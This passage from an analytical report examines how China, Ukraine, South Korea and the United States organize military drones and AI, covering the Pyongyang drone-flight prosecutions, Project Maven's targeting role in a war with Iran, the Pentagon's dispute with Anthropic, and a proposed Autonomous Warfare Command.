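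More recent research has not solved the problem. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) draws on interviews with military personnel and officials from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and elsewhere, most of whom did not want to be named. These people can describe how Chinese ships and pilots behave because they encounter them, but they cannot observe a cyber headquarters in the same way. The study has chapters on sea, air and missile, and land forces but none on space or cyber. Much of the other research comes from institutions that belong to the US military, which has an interest in how capable China appears.

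### Artificial intelligence without a branch of its own

Chinese doctrine describes military modernization in three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives armies engines and armor, "informatization" connects them through networks, and "intelligentization" builds AI into the whole force. In intelligentized warfare, AI would help commanders understand a battle and choose a response, and would guide large numbers of unmanned vehicles. The PLA wants to speed up work on all three by 2027, but according to the Pentagon, it is still developing the theory and doctrine for the third.

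China has not created a separate service or arm for AI. The Pentagon's report describes AI work in many parts of the PLA and does not identify any organization in charge of it. The uses differ a good deal:

- **Command.** The Information Support Force would probably supply the networks and software for AI tools that advise commanders. One PLA colonel wrote that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent thinking about operations, and predicted that better networks would reverse those shares.
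- **Cyber operations.** In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the Chinese military was using the commercial models DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training. They cited purchasing records in which it sought servers able to run such models for a command system. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) adds that people linked to a military cyber unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu, a leading AI company, though the committees did not learn what they discussed.
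- **Unmanned weapons.** The services are acquiring drones, and Chinese manufacturers advertise AI for navigation and for coordinating swarms. The Pentagon found that in 2024 most of these systems still needed people to set their targets in advance or steer them remotely.

Much of the research happens outside the PLA. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government uses research grants, state laboratories and industry associations to bring advances by companies and universities into military projects. Some of the technology is foreign. Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defense (Baptista 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

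This arrangement suits a technology that every force can use, and after the Strategic Support Force, Chinese leaders have reason to be wary of concentrating it in one organization. But the arrangement could lead the forces to test similar systems by different rules. An office inside the Central Military Commission may set common standards or have the power to halt an unsafe system, but the Pentagon's report does not mention one.

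Common standards would matter most for nuclear weapons. China has affirmed that humans must control the decision to use them. But the Pentagon believes China is also working toward being able to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. China's satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. The Aerospace Force helps provide that warning, and the Rocket Force would fire the missiles in response. If either force used AI to interpret the alerts, a leader with only minutes to decide would depend on software that the other force might never have tested.

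## Separate drone forces in Ukraine and South Korea

Ukraine and South Korea each built a new military organization around the drone. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, created in 2024, grew out of units that were already fighting. South Korea opened its Drone Operations Command in September 2023, when it was not fighting a war. In October 2024 the command sent drones over Pyongyang, North Korea's capital, and two courts have since found that President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted the flights to help him justify martial law. In November 2026 the South Korean defense ministry replaced the command with a headquarters that has no combat units.

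### From volunteers to a separate force

Civilians did much to start Ukrainian drone warfare. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began building and flying drones for the army. When Russia invaded the rest of the country in February 2022, soldiers bought commercial quadcopters with donated money and taught themselves to drop grenades from them. That July, Mykhailo Fedorov's digital ministry started the Army of Drones program to raise money, buy drones and train pilots. The army then formed drone companies inside its brigades, the formations of a few thousand soldiers that hold the front.

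President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch for unmanned systems on February 6, 2024, and it began work that June. Like a separate service, it recruits, trains and commands its own units, but it has never been the only Ukrainian force operating drones. Ordinary brigades kept their own drone units, which do much of the short-range scouting and attack. Ukraine's security service and military intelligence also run their own long-range strikes inside Russia.

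The new force grew partly by absorbing units that had already proved themselves. In February 2025 the defense ministry began the Drone Line project, which gave five of the best drone units extra people and equipment to make a strip 10 to 15 kilometers deep too dangerous for Russian troops to cross. Three of the five had begun as battalions of army brigades. Robert Brovdi, a grain trader who had volunteered in 2022, created another, Magyar's Birds, and took command of the whole force in June 2025. His rise shows that a drone specialist can reach the top of the drone force quickly, but it does not yet meet Rosen's promotion test.

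### Points for hits

Ukraine also rewards its drone units for results. A crew uploads video of each strike, officials check it, and the unit earns points that it can spend on drones and other equipment in an online government store. The government changes the point values to influence what units prioritize. In the spring of 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and killing a Russian soldier earned 6. By that autumn, the reward for killing a soldier had doubled to 12, and a unit that used a drone to help capture one alive could earn 120. Brigades also receive money to buy drones directly, and charities still supply many.

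The system covers brigade units as well as the Unmanned Systems Forces, so the two compete for the same rewards. It quickly shows commanders which equipment works, and it lets a good unit get more of it without waiting for a central purchasing office. But a unit that already has many drones and a busy stretch of front can score more easily, so the system may widen the gap between strong and weak units. It also rewards what a camera can record, so a crew that keeps a supply road open by scaring off attackers may have no video to upload.

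In late 2025 Brovdi said that his force had about 2 percent of Ukraine's military personnel and made roughly a third of the country's hits on Russian targets. Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones from all Ukrainian units had made about 820,000 hits confirmed on video during 2025. Both men and the units that supplied the figures had an interest in making them impressive. Video makes it harder to invent a strike, but a hit does not always destroy or kill its target, and two crews may film the same damaged vehicle.

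Taken literally, Brovdi's figures mean that the force made more than twenty times as many hits per person as the rest of the military. The rest of the military includes medics, cooks and the infantry who keep Russian soldiers away from the drone crews. A fairer comparison would be with drone operators in ordinary brigades who had similar equipment and similar numbers of targets. Without that comparison, the figures show that the force has very productive units, but not that separating them from the brigades made them productive. Several of these units were already among the best in the army before they joined.

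Officers in ordinary brigades complain that the favored units attract the best pilots and receive drones that the brigades also need. Brigades that lost a battalion to the new force had reason to object, since they had trained the battalion's crews and still had to defend their own sectors. Recruitment makes this worse, because Ukraine is short of infantry and many volunteers would rather fly drones than sit in a trench. The interservice school predicts this kind of rivalry over people and supplies. The rivalry is limited in one respect, because drones cannot hold ground and the new force can hardly claim that it could win the war alone.

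### Russia's counterpart

Russia set up a similar branch. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov announced the plan in December 2024, ten months after Zelensky's order, and an officer of the new Unmanned Systems Troops said in November 2025 that the branch had been formed. In the summer of 2024, Russia had already founded Rubikon, a center for elite drone units that hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles.

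Russia had its own reasons to create a drone branch, although doing so after Ukraine suggests imitation, which Farrell and Terriff count among the ways that militaries change. Russia was fighting the same war and had similar problems to solve. Its drone units also depended heavily on volunteers and donated equipment, and a central organization could give it more control over both. Russia would probably have greatly expanded its drone units even if Ukraine had left its own inside the brigades, so the new branch is weak evidence that one side's reorganization caused an arms race.

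### Why South Korea founded a drone command

On December 26, 2022, five North Korean drones crossed into South Korea, and one reached the edge of the no-fly zone around the president's office in Seoul. South Korean forces failed to shoot any of them down. The same day, they sent drones of their own across the border. President Yoon Suk Yeol demanded a specialized drone unit, and the Drone Operations Command opened in September 2023 as a joint organization with members from several services.

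The command had about 280 staff and its own combat units. The services mainly used drones for surveillance, while the command concentrated on strikes, according to *Korea replaces drone command with smaller, specialized headquarters* (Bahk, 2026). Like the Royal Air Force in 1918, the command was created in response to a failure of air defense but specialized in attack. However, there is little sign that the command's officers chose this role to justify their independence.

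### The flights over Pyongyang

In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop propaganda leaflets. South Korean prosecutors later alleged that the South had sent more than ten drones between October and November, according to JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek 30-year sentence for ex-president*. One drone crashed near Pyongyang, which let North Korea examine it.

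Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun at first denied the accusation, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny it. North Korea threatened to retaliate. Newsday's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026) reports that tensions rose sharply but no clash followed. On December 3 Yoon declared martial law anyway. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers got in and voted down the declaration, which lasted about six hours.

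Investigators then began to examine the drone flights as part of the preparation for martial law. They found notes on the phone of Yeo In-hyung, who led the military's counterintelligence command. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon, ex-military officials indicted for allegedly provoking North to justify martial law* quotes one from October or November 2024: "the enemy must conduct a strategic military provocation." Another proposed a target that would force North Korea to respond to avoid losing face. Financial News' *Special Prosecutor Team for Insurrection and Treason Files Additional Charges Against Yoon* (2025) adds that a note from November listed politicians to arrest, including the opposition leader.

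Yoon's lawyers argued that the flights were a legitimate response to the thousands of balloons carrying trash that North Korea had sent south that year. The Seoul Central District Court rejected this argument in June 2026. It found that Yoon, Kim and Yeo had discussed martial law from September 2024 and needed a situation that would permit it. According to the newspaper 경향신문 (Kyunghyang Shinmun), the court also argued that Kim had pressed ahead with the flights even when no balloons were coming. The court sentenced Yoon and Kim to 30 years in prison and Yeo to 15, for benefiting the enemy and abusing their power.

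On December 4, 2026, the Seoul High Court cut the sentences to 23 years for Yoon and Kim and 10 for Yeo. It agreed that Yoon had approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law, and found that he believed he could use his authority as commander-in-chief "for political gains," according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

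The appeal judges disagreed with the lower court mainly about harm. The crime of benefiting the enemy requires actual damage to the country's military interests, and they held that a greater risk of fighting was not enough. *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* (박, 2026) explains that they also thought prosecutors had not proved that the defendants meant to leak secrets such as the drones' routes. Its headline says there was no harm to military interests. But Xinhua's *尹锡悦涉“无人机事件”案二审被判有期徒刑23年* (张 and 孙, 2026) reports that the court upheld the conviction and found that the operation had damaged those interests in several ways. The two accounts can be reconciled if the court rejected some of the alleged harms and accepted others. The case could still go to the Supreme Court.

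### Who gave the orders

Witnesses inside the military said Yoon had directly ordered the drone commander, Major General Kim Yong-dae, to carry out the operation, bypassing the defense ministry and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to an early report, Asia News Network's *From Pyongyang drone flights to Marine’s death, special probes turn sights*.

The court, however, found that the defense minister was one of the operation's leaders, so the operation hardly bypassed the ministry. The Joint Chiefs also knew about it. Financial News (2026) reports that their chairman, Kim Myung-soo, and others kept opposing the flights, but the minister repeatedly ordered that the flights go ahead. Because the defendants had pressed on despite this opposition and had done nothing to bring about North Korea's restraint, the court refused to count that restraint in their favor.

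General Kim's part is less clear. Prosecutors concluded that he did not know about the plans for martial law, so they did not charge him with benefiting the enemy, but they did charge him with offenses that included deceiving officials and instigating the falsification of documents. The defense ministry removed him in December 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense Removes Drone Commander and Prosecution Chief* reports that he was accused of directing the operation without following the proper chain of command. He received a three-year suspended sentence, which the High Court reduced to two and a half years.

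A commander can thus carry out a provocation without sharing its purpose. Kim Yong-dae's superiors could present the flights as psychological warfare against a country that was sending balloons, which would have sounded plausible to most of the people involved. Prosecutors charged no junior officers or members of the Joint Chiefs.

### The end of the command

South Korea's defense ministry announced in June 2026 that it would reorganize its drone forces. In its policy paper, the ministry said that the existing drone command's work overlapped with that of the services' own drone units, and that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East called for a new structure, according to 刘 (2026), *韩国无人机作战体系加速成形*, an article in the Chinese military press. The Defense Drone Headquarters replaced the command and began work on November 1.

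| | Drone Operations Command, 2023–2026 | Defense Drone Headquarters, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 280 | 100 |
| Share who are majors or above | 17 percent | More than 50 percent |
| Combat units | Its own | None |
| Main work | Drone strikes | Planning, testing and faster purchasing |
| Who flies drone strikes | The command | The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps |
| Who coordinates them with other operations | | The Joint Chiefs of Staff |

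South Korea has turned a joint command into something like a central office. An official told Bahk that drone strikes "need to be integrated with other capabilities, including artillery and aircraft," and that defense against drones had to work with existing air defenses. The ministry also wants drones to become ordinary equipment. It plans to train all 500,000 members of the armed forces to use them and to have about 110,000 drones by 2029, more than half for training.

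These are good military reasons, and they may be the real ones. The Pyongyang scandal gave the government another reason to close the command, but the ministry publicly justified the decision on efficiency grounds. The change also moves decisions far down the ranks, since squads and platoons will be able to fly drones themselves. Liu warns that this could cause more airspace conflicts and accidental attacks on friendly troops. It also becomes easier to fly a drone across the border by mistake when thousands of small units have drones that can cross it.

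### Form or intent

Ukraine's drone units had to show every day that their methods worked, and many people outside any one unit could see the results. South Korea's drone command was small, its missions were secret, and no battle tested whether they made military sense. The evidence points more strongly to the people who gave the orders than to the command's size or secrecy as the cause of the Pyongyang episode.

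The same president had sent drones into North Korea in December 2022, before the command existed, so South Korea could already fly drones across the border without it. The military launched the 2022 flights within hours of a North Korean incursion, in response to it, and announced them. In 2024 leaders were looking for a crisis, and they kept the flights secret.

Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun also used conventional units for their plans, including the soldiers they sent to block the National Assembly in December 2024. Since they could get soldiers to do that, they could probably have found someone to fly a drone without a new organization built around the technology.

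Having a separate drone command may still have made the operation easier. The command specialized in strikes, so it had suitable aircraft and crews in one place, and few people needed to know about a mission. If the drones had belonged to the Army or Air Force, more senior officers would have had a chance to object or to ask why leaflets were worth the risk of a war. But the operation's main opponents, including the most senior officer in the armed forces, were already in the normal chain of command, and the defense minister overruled them. This is therefore the weakest part of the argument that a separate command mattered.

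The third route from organization to risk, through control and safety, therefore looks different here than it did with Strategic Air Command, where the worry was that officers would hide dangers from civilian leaders. In Seoul the danger came from the civilian leaders themselves, and officers who saw the risk had no power to stop them. A special prosecutor with access to phones and files established what the flights had been for, but only after an attempt at martial law had failed and the government had changed.

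The 2026 reorganization deals with only part of this problem. More people will know about a mission if the services own the drones and the Joint Chiefs coordinate them, but a minister who can overrule the chairman can still order it. A law requiring the chairman's written consent, or prompt notice to a National Assembly committee, for any peacetime flight into North Korea would have obstructed the 2024 operation more directly, whichever organization owned the drones.

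## The Pentagon's AI offices, from Project Maven to 2026

Ukraine and South Korea built separate organizations around drones, but the Pentagon at first treated AI as a technology that every service would share. From 2017 it gave a series of central offices the job of spreading AI through the military. It did not announce a command for drones and robots until September 2026, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The central offices could buy tools and write standards, but they could not make the services use either. Their biggest success, a targeting system called Maven, spread because commanders wanted it. US forces relied on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, less than a year after the Pentagon cut most of the staff of its independent testing office.

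### Three offices in five years

In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created Project Maven, a small team under the Pentagon's intelligence chief. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the team bought software that could find vehicles and people in it. Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, had a narrow task and willing customers. He did not need any service to change how it recruited, trained or fought.

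Shanahan then became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon set up in June 2018 to spread AI across the military. The services had to consult the center about AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, but it could not veto those projects or order a service to adopt a tool. Congress was also reluctant to let the center spend money as it chose. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) recounts a meeting at which a House subcommittee demanded a line-by-line account of the center's funding request. Shanahan, who had wanted room to experiment, said he left feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes."

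In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center with its data office and a team of software engineers to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Its head reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking civilian. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office one level down, under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

| | Project Maven | JAIC | CDAO |
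|---|---|---|---|
| Began | April 2017 | June 2018 | February 2022 |
| Reported to | Under secretary for intelligence | Chief information officer, then the deputy secretary from 2021 | Deputy secretary, then the under secretary for research and engineering from August 2025 |
| Approximate budget | $70 million in its first year | $90 million in fiscal year 2019, more than $200 million in 2020 | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
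| Main powers | Buying software for analysts | Advice on large AI projects; its own contracts, up to $75 million a year, from 2021 | AI and data policy, shared software, contracts with AI companies |
| What it could not do | Set rules for other AI projects | Veto a service's project or make it adopt a tool | Control the services' budgets, training or promotions |

The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025, so the CDAO controlled only part of the money.

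Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new strategy on January 9, 2026, to speed up AI adoption. Managers of priority projects had to report monthly on how fast they were deploying AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Buyers had to favor companies that could deliver new models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth also called for a "wartime approach" to removing obstacles and counted testing and certification among them. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what its users intend.

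These deadlines gave the central office more leverage, but the services still trained and promoted the people who would use the tools. Money was becoming less of a constraint. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI and for a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026). That figure covers a much broader category than the $1.8 billion of two years earlier.

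### How Maven spread

Google supplied software for Project Maven until 2018, when thousands of its employees protested and the company announced it would not renew the contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main supplier and built a larger system, the Maven Smart System, around the image analysis. It combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. An operator can mark an object as a possible target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and send the chosen option onward for action. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems to do this.

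Around 2022 the Pentagon divided responsibility for Maven among the CDAO, the under secretary for intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. Maven kept growing despite this awkward arrangement. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, at first to supply the system to five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command used the system by March 2026.

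On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. Such a program has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg put the CDAO in charge of running Maven and the Army in charge of its contracts.

The change was aimed partly at the services. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, said the services had not organized training and maintenance for Maven because it lacked this status. A central office could give commanders a tool they liked, but getting the services to support it took an order from the deputy secretary. Probasco also thought Maven had grown so quickly because it had very little structure,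 and worried that its new status would discourage innovation.

Despite the order, each service is still developing its own software for assigning targets and coordinating weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026). The interservice school would predict this. With several systems, one fault will not affect every force, but testers have more to check and the services will find it harder to fight together.

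### Why software spread faster than drones

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. The groups overlap, but the examples help explain why Maven spread more easily than autonomous drones.

From 2014 the Army paired its Shadow drones with Apache attack helicopters. Infantry brigades had valued the Shadow as a scout, but Apache units considered it a liability because it took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Shadow's usefulness thus depended a good deal on which part of the Army owned it. The Army still kept the program until 2025, partly because it promoted officers who persisted and reported success. In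 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

A central initiative called Replicator ran into a different problem. In 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She used the services' existing money to avoid creating new bureaucracy. The services then insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the drones. By the August 2025 deadline Replicator had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. American industry's limited capacity to build drones also contributed to the shortfall.

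Maven needed no factories, and it helped headquarters do a job they already had. This fits Wilson's view that organizations readily accept equipment that suits their existing tasks. But software can also meet resistance. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship's captain postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

Steckler wants the Pentagon to lower most of these barriers but to modernize testing and oversight rather than eliminate them, because troops will not use systems they distrust. The captain's decision supports that argument. But distrust is a less reliable safeguard when a system is popular, as Maven is.

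### Who checks the systems

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but a person does not have to approve every shot. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that a commander can meet the standard by assessing the situation and deciding to use a weapon that then operates by itself.

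Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but under the 2026 defense law the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days. The public has little way to judge how well the reviews work, because the Pentagon rarely discusses which weapons it has reviewed (DefenseScoop, 2026).

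On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also called for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how the new version would keep autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time for analysis. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public rule.

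Maven may fall outside that rule because the directive defines autonomy by what a weapon does, not by what the software that proposes targets does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. People still approve Maven's targets, which is a reason against doing so, but a weaker one if they have too little time to examine what they approve.

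In 1983 Congress created an office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to test whether weapons and other equipment work in realistic combat conditions. Its staff do not work for the programs they judge, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, according to Steckler. He justified the cuts by saying that many of the office's functions were redundant or went beyond what the law required. Two former directors warned that troops could receive new tools that fail when they are most needed.

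Slow testing does have drawbacks. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks, and its soldiers stop using whatever fails. That works for cheap drones whose crews can see the results every day. It would work less well for targeting software, because a headquarters may not learn for weeks that a building it attacked was misidentified in the database.

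Because the testing office is smaller, more of the checking falls to officials who also have to deploy AI quickly. The 2026 defense law put the CDAO in charge of a team that will develop a common way to assess AI models, but the CDAO also runs Maven. Michael, who supervises the CDAO, leads the office that authorizes Maven to operate on military networks. The schedule is also a problem, because the team's framework is not due until June 2027 and it has until January 2028 to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems, while under Hegseth's strategy the military should be able to deploy a new model within 30 days of its release.

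Congress was considering further checks in the 2027 defense bill. The House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. Brown, a lawyer at Wiley Rein, calls it the first of its kind and says officials would use it to track, analyze and correct problems. Officers at Strategic Air Command had career reasons to play down near-disasters, which suggests that such a program could be valuable. It also suggests that the program will collect few honest reports unless people can file them without hurting their chances of promotion, and that someone outside the office responsible for a system should read the reports.

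The Senate committee's draft was more detailed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it would require ways for people to intervene in or shut down a system, along with records of how the system selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The independent testing office would have to make sure the systems worked as expected, even though the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Neither chamber's proposals had become law by early December 2026.

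### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Steckler cites an official who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's AI model, raised it to 5,000. If these figures are right, staff could prepare targets much faster than American forces attacked them, so finding targets was probably not the main limit on the bombing. Steckler notes that faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

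American forces were striking 340 targets a day, or roughly one every four minutes. Many people were working at once, so this rate does not measure how long anyone spent checking a particular target.

One strike hit a school in Minab. Steckler reports that it killed more than 175 children and teachers. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

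More than one of these causes could have contributed. Maven might have worked as designed and displayed a database entry that still listed the building as a military site, and a person might have approved the strike without checking a recent photograph. A similar error happened without modern AI in 1999, when American bombers hit China's embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases did not show its current location. AI could make such errors more common by increasing the number of targets people have to check. Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval might not ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

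Only the military's records can settle what happened at Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in May that the investigation was nearly finished. By November 26 the Pentagon had still not released its findings. A useful report would give the age of the intelligence, identify who or what proposed the site, and explain what happened to the reported warnings. It would also state what the people who approved the strike saw and how long they had. The Senate draft would require future systems to keep some of these records but would not require the Pentagon to publish them.

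### The dispute over Claude

Hegseth's January strategy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, the day before the war began, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits, as Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

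The Pentagon argued that the government, not a private company, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Human Rights Watch took the decision as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. A supplier's contract is a weak safeguard in any case, because the military can buy from someone else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded.

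Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's two designations of Anthropic, which were made under separate laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

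The war showed how much the military depended on a company it considered a risk. In March, Bloomberg (2026) reported that Maven had integrated Claude and that American forces were using the system widely against Iran. Trump's June memorandum tried to reduce this kind of dependence. It called for buying models from several suppliers, and for contracts or other measures to prevent any company from disabling or significantly changing a military AI system without government approval. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, says the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but the memorandum refers to repeated conduct and allows temporary exceptions.

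Such rules would make it harder for a supplier to shut down a system during a war. They could also delay an urgent correction if a company found its model making dangerous mistakes, unless the Pentagon had people who could quickly evaluate the change. They would do little to reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the military's main command system would tie the Pentagon to the company for a decade. The Pentagon could probably replace the language model inside Maven more easily than Maven itself.

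## The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the US military. It would be a joint command with some of the powers of a service, and Hegseth wants it working by October 1, 2027. By early December 2026, Congress had not granted those powers or provided most of the money. The command's approved mission is to produce large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. A Senate bill would also have a command of this kind test them. Neither the bill's plan for the command nor the mission statement makes it responsible for limiting how the military uses them.

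### From a working group to a combatant command

In 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to succeed Replicator, an initiative that had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* describes the group as a "pathfinder" for AI, unmanned systems and the software that coordinates them. The Pentagon placed the group in Special Operations Command, which can buy equipment quickly and already works with every service, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

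The group had received about $226 million. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it, roughly 240 times as much. That request was more than the whole Space Force received in 2026. The total request for drones and defenses against them was about $74 billion.

In April 2026, before a central organization existed, General Francis Donovan, who leads US forces in Latin America and the Caribbean, ordered his headquarters, U.S. Southern Command, to create its own autonomous warfare unit. *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced the unit on April 24. Its main purposes were to fight drug cartels and respond to disasters. On April 29 Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare. He did not say whether he meant Donovan's unit or a new headquarters for the whole military.

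In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a full combatant command for robotics, led by a four-star officer (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026). Hegseth's September plan was also for a full combatant command, which would be the military's twelfth (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). The committee's proposal may have encouraged him to plan a larger organization than he had in April, though he presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting.

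### What the Senate bill would create

Hegseth described the command only in outline. It would have "service-like authorities," which the Pentagon would work out with Congress. The services would create new career fields for robotics, and each would set up a component command, as Myers and Tucker reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A component command is a headquarters that supplies a joint command with people and equipment.

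The Senate committee's design is much more detailed. Section 917 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the NDAA, would allow, but not require, the president to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The command would prepare forces, write doctrine and set standards that let machines from different services work together.

It would not normally direct those forces in battle. Its commander could take control of operations in another command's area only if the commander there handed over control or the defense secretary ordered it. The new command would also pay for smaller headquarters under the regional commanders.

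The command could sign contracts of up to $20 million for experiments, prototypes and the first systems to enter use. That would buy 200 Switchblade drones at the $100,000 each cost under Replicator. The limit would not apply to equipment that a military service had already put in an approved catalog with fixed prices, so the command could order drones in quantity once they were listed there.

The bill covers AI linked to unmanned systems or to defenses against them, so targeting software such as Maven seems to fall mostly outside the proposed command. The bill also excludes space systems, autonomous cyber tools, nuclear control networks, and missile warning systems. The command would therefore own a large share of the military's robots but only some of its AI.

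### Special Operations Command as a precedent

The proposal borrows heavily from Special Operations Command. In April 1980 an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed and eight servicemen died. The services had assembled the rescue force from units with little experience working together. Congress decided that special operations needed a single headquarters with its own budget, and created one by law in 1986 despite Pentagon resistance.

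| | Special Operations Command | Robotics command in the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it is built around | A set of missions, such as raids and training foreign forces | A class of equipment |
| Budget | Its own category | Its own category |
| Purchasing | Equipment specific to its missions | Contracts up to $20 million for trials and early use, plus catalog orders |
| Promotions | The services | The services, through dedicated robotics tracks |
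| Operations | Mostly supplies forces to regional commanders; can run selected missions | Supplies forces to regional commanders; can direct them only by transfer or order |

Special Operations Command shows that a joint headquarters can buy its own equipment and build a strong professional identity without becoming a service. Cyber Command is following the same model. But special operators are a small group doing work that most soldiers never do, while many ordinary soldiers, sailors and pilots will use drones. The new command would therefore have to set standards for people who mostly work for other parts of the military.

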